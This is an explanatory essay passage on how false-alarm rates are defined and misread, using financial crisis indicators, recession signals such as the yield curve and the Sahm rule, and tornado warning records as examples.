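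Liu also compares the models by a penalty that adds a weight for each missed episode to the number of false alarms per year. The random forest does better than XGBoost once that weight passes 9.4. But the formula counts misses over the whole test and false alarms over a single year. In a ten-year test, the one extra episode that the random forest caught would come with about 94 extra false alarms, so a user would prefer the random forest only if they considered a miss more than about 94 times as bad as a false alarm.

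Across the 32 versions, the random forest's hit rate varied by up to 75 percentage points, and its false alarms by up to 55 a year. When Liu raised the required fall from 8% to 10%, some versions had so few events left that several scores were zero or could not be calculated.

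## Reading a false-signal rate in practice

The value-at-risk indicator raised 7 false alarms on the S&P 500 in fifteen and a half years. An author could correctly calculate a "false-signal rate" of 35%, 29%, 0.4% or 0.2% from that count, depending on the denominator.

### One record, several rates

| False alarms divided by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 7 / 20 | 35% |
| All alarms (false-alarm ratio) | 7 / 24 | 29% |
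| Hits | 7 / 17 | 0.41 |
| Quiet two-day periods | 7 / 1,925 | 0.4% |
| Quiet days (false positive rate) | 7 / 3,880 | 0.2% |
| Years | 7 / 15.5 | one every 2.2 years |

The fourth row divides the sample into about 1,945 separate two-day periods, because events are defined as two-day falls, and excludes the 20 periods with an event. Counting in days instead halves the rate, although the alarms are the same. A fund manager can use the last row directly because it gives the expected number of unnecessary hedges.

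Peng and colleagues add another possible reading by calling their 15% miss rate a "false report rate". Their written definition of the miss rate also refers to "false warning samples" as a share of actual falls. Taken literally, that is 7 out of 20, or 35%, but the formula beside it counts misses. They conclude that value at risk has a lower false reporting rate than the other indicators, which is true of misses but not of false alarms. On average over the five indexes, 34% of the value-at-risk alarms were false, compared with 30% for the highest block volatility and 32% for the gap between block averages.

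The noise-to-signal ratio is also easy to misread. It divides the false positive rate by the hit rate, which gives 0.002 here. The BIS describes it as the ratio of false alarms to correctly predicted events, which could be read as 7 / 17, or 0.41.

Meteorologists have run into this confusion too. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the American "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that 76% of warnings were not followed by a tornado. Read as a false positive rate, 0.76 would mean that warnings were in force for about three-quarters of all tornado-free time. In a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), they changed "rate" to "ratio" and acknowledged that they had also swapped the labels for forecasts and observed events in their four-cell table. Of 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001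 and 2007, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

The correction advises authors to show how they calculated each score. It also suggests calling the false positive rate "probability of false detection" and the false-alarm ratio "probability of false alarm". The second name is a poor choice because radar engineers already use it for the false positive rate, so showing the calculation is the better advice.

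When a paper gives no formula, a reader can usually work out the denominator in three steps:

1. Look for a partner that brings the rate to 100%. A rate of 29.2% beside a precision of 70.8% is a false-alarm ratio, and 15% beside a hit rate of 85% is a miss rate.
2. Multiply the rate by each total in the paper and see which product is a whole number. Fifteen percent of 24 alarms is 3.6, which is impossible, while 15% of 20 events is 3. This works well for small totals and badly for thousands of days.
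3. Check whether the size is plausible. A false-alarm ratio of 0.4% would take about 250 hits for each false alarm, and hardly any crisis record has 250 events, so a rate that low is almost certainly a share of quiet periods.

If none of this settles the matter, the rate is not worth quoting.

### What an alarm adds to the base rate

An indicator with a false-alarm ratio of 77% can still be useful, because the ratio has to be judged against the base rate of crises. Hennig and colleagues report that when their index of asset-price growth and volatility was above its 80th percentile, a banking crisis began within 12 quarters 22.7% of the time. About 77% of the signals were therefore false alarms, but the crisis rate after a signal was more than three times the base rate of 6.8%.

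When the sample is split by income, the probability of a crisis rose after an alarm from 9.2% to 29.1% in advanced economies and from 5.3% to 18.3% in emerging and low-income countries. The indicator looks much worse in the poorer group on precision alone, but the probability rose by a factor of 3.5 there, compared with 3.2 in advanced economies.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tests how well booms predict crises in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, using Baron, Verner and Xiong's crisis list. A country enters the "red zone" when its three-year growth in debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of the sample and its asset price growth is in the top third. Business debt is paired with share prices, and household debt with home prices. A looser "yellow zone" takes in the top two-fifths of debt growth and the top two-thirds of price growth.

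| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Crisis within three years | Crises caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 | 3% |
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 | 11% |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 | 16% |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 | 21% |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 | 59% |

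Greenwood and colleagues compare the 45% and 37% with a crisis probability of about 7% in normal times, when neither debt nor asset prices are growing unusually fast. The base rate is higher. Crises began in 4% of all country-years, so a three-year stretch picked at random would include the start of one about 12% of the time. Compared with that base rate, the business signal makes a crisis about four times as likely, rather than the six times implied by the 7%, and the yellow zone less than doubles the chance.

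The table also counts signals in the third column but crises in the fourth. Denmark was in the business red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which gives three correct signals but only one crisis caught. Greenwood and colleagues count this way so that one crisis cannot add three successes to the hit rate.

The zone limits come from the whole sample, but the results were similar when the limits used only past data and when the analysis stopped before the 2008 crisis.

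A reader can also combine a country's alarm with the share of countries in the red zone. Booms tend to occur in many countries at once, and adding this share improved the predictions considerably. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in it, and the model put Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%. Germany's crisis came in 2008. For the United States, the estimate rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

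Greenwood and colleagues calculate how high the probability of a crisis should be before a government acts. They assume that a crisis costs one and a half years of GDP, spread over the future. A strong measure, such as a large increase in bank capital requirements, makes a crisis 30% less severe but costs 1% of GDP for two years if no crisis was coming. With these numbers, the government should choose a threshold that catches 68% of crises, at which a crisis follows 31% of signals. The either-red-zone signal is close to this threshold. Hardly ever acting would be the right policy only if the measure made a crisis about 2% less severe.

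They describe 31% as the probability above which to act, but it is the average for all signals at the best threshold, and the weakest of those signals are worth acting on at a lower probability. A miss costs 45% of GDP here and a false alarm 2%, so under the cost rule the minimum probability for acting is about 4% a year, or roughly 12% over three years. Their assumptions therefore favor acting earlier than they recommend. The most doubtful assumption is the 30%, because they say they lack rigorous estimates of how much any preventive measure helps compared with what it costs.

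### When is a false alarm false?

Some signals count as false alarms only because they came early. The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis began in 2007. The signals of 2002 and 2003 are false alarms with a three-year window but hits with a five-year window, which Drehmann and Juselius used. A bank regulator who raised capital requirements in 2002 and kept them high would have been glad of the warning in 2007, while one who gave up after three quiet years would have relaxed the rules shortly before the crisis. But an investor who sold American shares at the end of 2002 would have missed a rise of about 60% in the S&P 500 over the next four years.

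Other false alarms are near misses. If the label requires a 5% fall and the index falls by 4.9% after an alarm, the alarm counts as false, just like one that preceded a rally. The simplest remedy is to publish the largest fall within each false alarm's warning window. Seven false alarms followed by falls of about 4.5% would suggest that the indicator is good and that the cutoff happened to be slightly too high to count them.

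Greenwood and colleagues' red zones missed 18 of the 50 crises, but 9 of those were in the yellow zone, with debt or asset prices growing a little too slowly to qualify as red. The economy did badly after most of these nine, so missing them mattered. But catching them with the yellow zone means accepting 412 country-years of false signals instead of 109, or about 34 more for each extra crisis caught. Of the nine crises that even the yellow zone missed, seven came soon after an earlier crisis, like Japan's in 1997 and 2001, and a boom indicator shouldn't be expected to catch those.

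They also checked GDP growth after the signals. Over three years, it was 1.3 percentage points above normal after false business signals and 0.9 points below normal after false household signals, and neither difference was statistically significant. After true signals, it was 4.7 points below normal for business and 6.7 points below for household. So most of the false alarms were not hidden crises. Greenwood and colleagues take this as a hint that false alarms cost the economy little, which goes too far. They defined the red zone decades later, so no government was acting on it. Normal growth shows that those booms ended harmlessly, but not what restraining them would have cost.

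A false-signal rate is hardest to interpret when policy has averted some crises. Suppose an indicator raises 20 alarms, 8 of which would have ended in a crisis without a response. Governments respond to every alarm and prevent half of the crises, so the record shows 4 hits and 16 false alarms, a precision of 20%. A second indicator also raises 20 alarms, but only 4 would have ended in a crisis, and governments either do nothing or have no effect, so its record is the same. The first indicator's alarms were justified twice as often and led governments to prevent four crises, but no score calculated from the four counts can distinguish the two indicators.

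Outside evidence can help a little. Economists could compare alarms that led to action with alarms that governments ignored, but governments tend to act when things look worst, which would make the action seem harmful. Alarms from before anyone watched the indicator are better evidence because no one was responding to them, which is an advantage of scoring the red zone on past data. But central banks were already raising interest rates in some of those booms for other reasons. The problem hardly arises for a small investor, whose hedge does not stop the market from falling.

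### Two recession signals

An indicator with a good record recently gave an alarm in the United States. Long-term government debt usually pays a higher interest rate than short-term debt. When it pays less, the yield curve is inverted, and the economist Campbell Harvey showed in his 1986 doctoral thesis that this tends to happen before recessions. The gap between ten-year and three-month rates turned negative in the autumn of 2022 and stayed negative until December 2024. No recession began in the three years after it turned negative.

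In January 2023 Harvey noted that his indicator had preceded all eight recessions since 1968 without a false alarm, but said he had reasons to think this signal was false. Employers were short of workers, so people who lost their jobs could find others quickly. The indicator had also become famous, and companies that expected a recession might cut back early enough to soften it. This second reason is another example of the averted-crisis problem, and again we can't tell from the record whether the warning helped avert a recession.

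The perfect record was also weaker evidence than it looked. By the method used earlier to predict future misses, an indicator that has been right 8 times out of 8 has about a one-in-ten chance of being wrong the next time. One of the eight hits was the 2020 recession, which followed an inversion in 2019 but was caused by a pandemic that bond investors can't have foreseen. The new false alarm lowers precision to 8 out of 9, or 89%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 57% to 98%. That is still far better than chance, since a random alarm with an 18-month window would have been right about a fifth of the time. Extending the window to three years to defend the indicator would raise a random alarm's chance of being right to more than 40%.

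The Sahm rule is meant to detect a recession in its first months, not to forecast one. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed it as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. A strict scorer, who credits only alarms raised before a recession starts, would count all of these as late. They still suit a government that only needs quick confirmation, since the official dating of a recession can take a year.

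The figures published on 2 August 2024 put the indicator at 0.53. Sahm immediately said she doubted a recession had begun. Unemployment was rising partly because more people, many of them recent immigrants, had started looking for work, which raises the rate even without layoffs. By October the reading was back below the threshold, and no recession followed. Sahm has described the rule as a pattern in past data, not a law of nature. If the payments she proposed had been law, the government would have sent out money while the economy was growing. That would have been a real cost, but a small one compared with the cost of responding late to a deep recession.

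Both economists were right to discount their own indicators, but making a habit of it is dangerous. In March 2006 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave plausible reasons why a very flat yield curve did not point to a slowdown, and a recession began in December 2007. Anyone who overrides alarms should record each decision and the reason for it at the time, and then score the overrides like any other forecast.

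### How many false alarms people will accept

Tornado warnings are useful for studying tolerance for false alarms because a warning cannot prevent a tornado, so a false alarm is never a tornado that the warning averted. The US National Weather Service aims for a hit rate of at least 72% and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%, which allows about seven in ten warnings to be false. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the service met the false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years after 2010 but never met the hit-rate goal after 2011. A news article, *How to improve tornado warnings at the National Weather Service*, gives a hit rate of 61.2% and a false-alarm ratio of 70% for 2020.

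Those two figures imply an F1 of 0.40. Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 had an F1 of 0.37, but they covered whole districts. Modern forecasters warn much smaller areas, where a tornado is far less likely at any given time, so the small difference in F1 doesn't mean that forecasting has barely improved.

The hit rate may have fallen because forecasters chose to warn less often. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings after the tornadoes of spring 2011 because they wanted to reduce false alarms. As forecasters issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes occurred without one.

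Whether that was wise depends on whether people stop responding after too many false alarms, the "cry wolf" effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared places with different false-alarm ratios and found that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Longer lead times had an effect of about the same size, so they concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse.

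Later studies disagree about whether people take less protective action where false alarms are common. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents to two of the four surveys thought that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true figure in their counties was 87%. People's beliefs did not correlate with their county's actual ratio, and the actual ratio did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. An earlier survey of 804 residents, which Lim and colleagues discuss, also found no link between actual and perceived ratios, but found less protective action where the actual ratio was high.

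The null result is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. The average respondent's county had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so its false-alarm ratio depended heavily on luck, and for 30% of respondents every warning in the county had been false. This noise pushes an estimated effect towards zero. The survey also relied on people's memories of what they had done. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are harder to misreport, and controlled for the strength and frequency of tornadoes. However, places with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure. A modest cry-wolf effect seems more likely than none, and it is probably smaller than forecasters used to fear.

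The number of false alarms each user sees may matter more than the ratio. Forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. At a ratio of 70%, that is about 2,000 false alarms nationwide, but the average respondent's county in the southeastern survey had about two a year. A family spends a few minutes in a shelter during each one, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude afterwards. False banking alarms are rarer and much more expensive, so the tornado evidence is little help in judging how many a finance ministry would tolerate.

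Bewley and colleagues also found a flaw in how the weather service reports lead time. A tornado near Dallas in December 2022 was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. The official lead time was 2.65 minutes, not the zero most readers would expect, because the service calculates a lead time for each minute of the tornado's path and averages them, so a late warning still counts for the later minutes. The agency's public pages described the older measure, which counts only the time before touchdown. Across all tornadoes, the official method added 0.85 minutes, or 12%. The service missed its lead-time goal overall but met it for the most destructive tornadoes, which the average did not show.

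### What a usable report states

An author can prevent most of these misunderstandings with a short table. The table below covers the value-at-risk indicator on the S&P 500, with "not stated" marking the items that Peng and colleagues leave out. If there is no room for a table, one sentence is enough, such as "The indicator caught 17 of 20 falls, 17 of its 24 alarms were right, and it gave a false alarm every 2.2 years."

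| Item | Value-at-risk indicator, S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Four counts | 17 hits, 7 false alarms, 3 misses, about 3,880 quiet days (estimated) |
| Label rule | Two-day fall of more than 5%; treatment of overlapping falls not stated |
| Warning window | Not stated |
| Late alarms | Not stated |
| Base rate | About 0.5% of days, or 1% of two-day periods |
| 95% intervals | Precision 51% to 85%, miss rate 5% to 36%, both too narrow because falls cluster |
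| False alarms per year | 0.45 |
| Lead time | Two trading days claimed for the crisis-level alarm; not stated for ordinary alarms |
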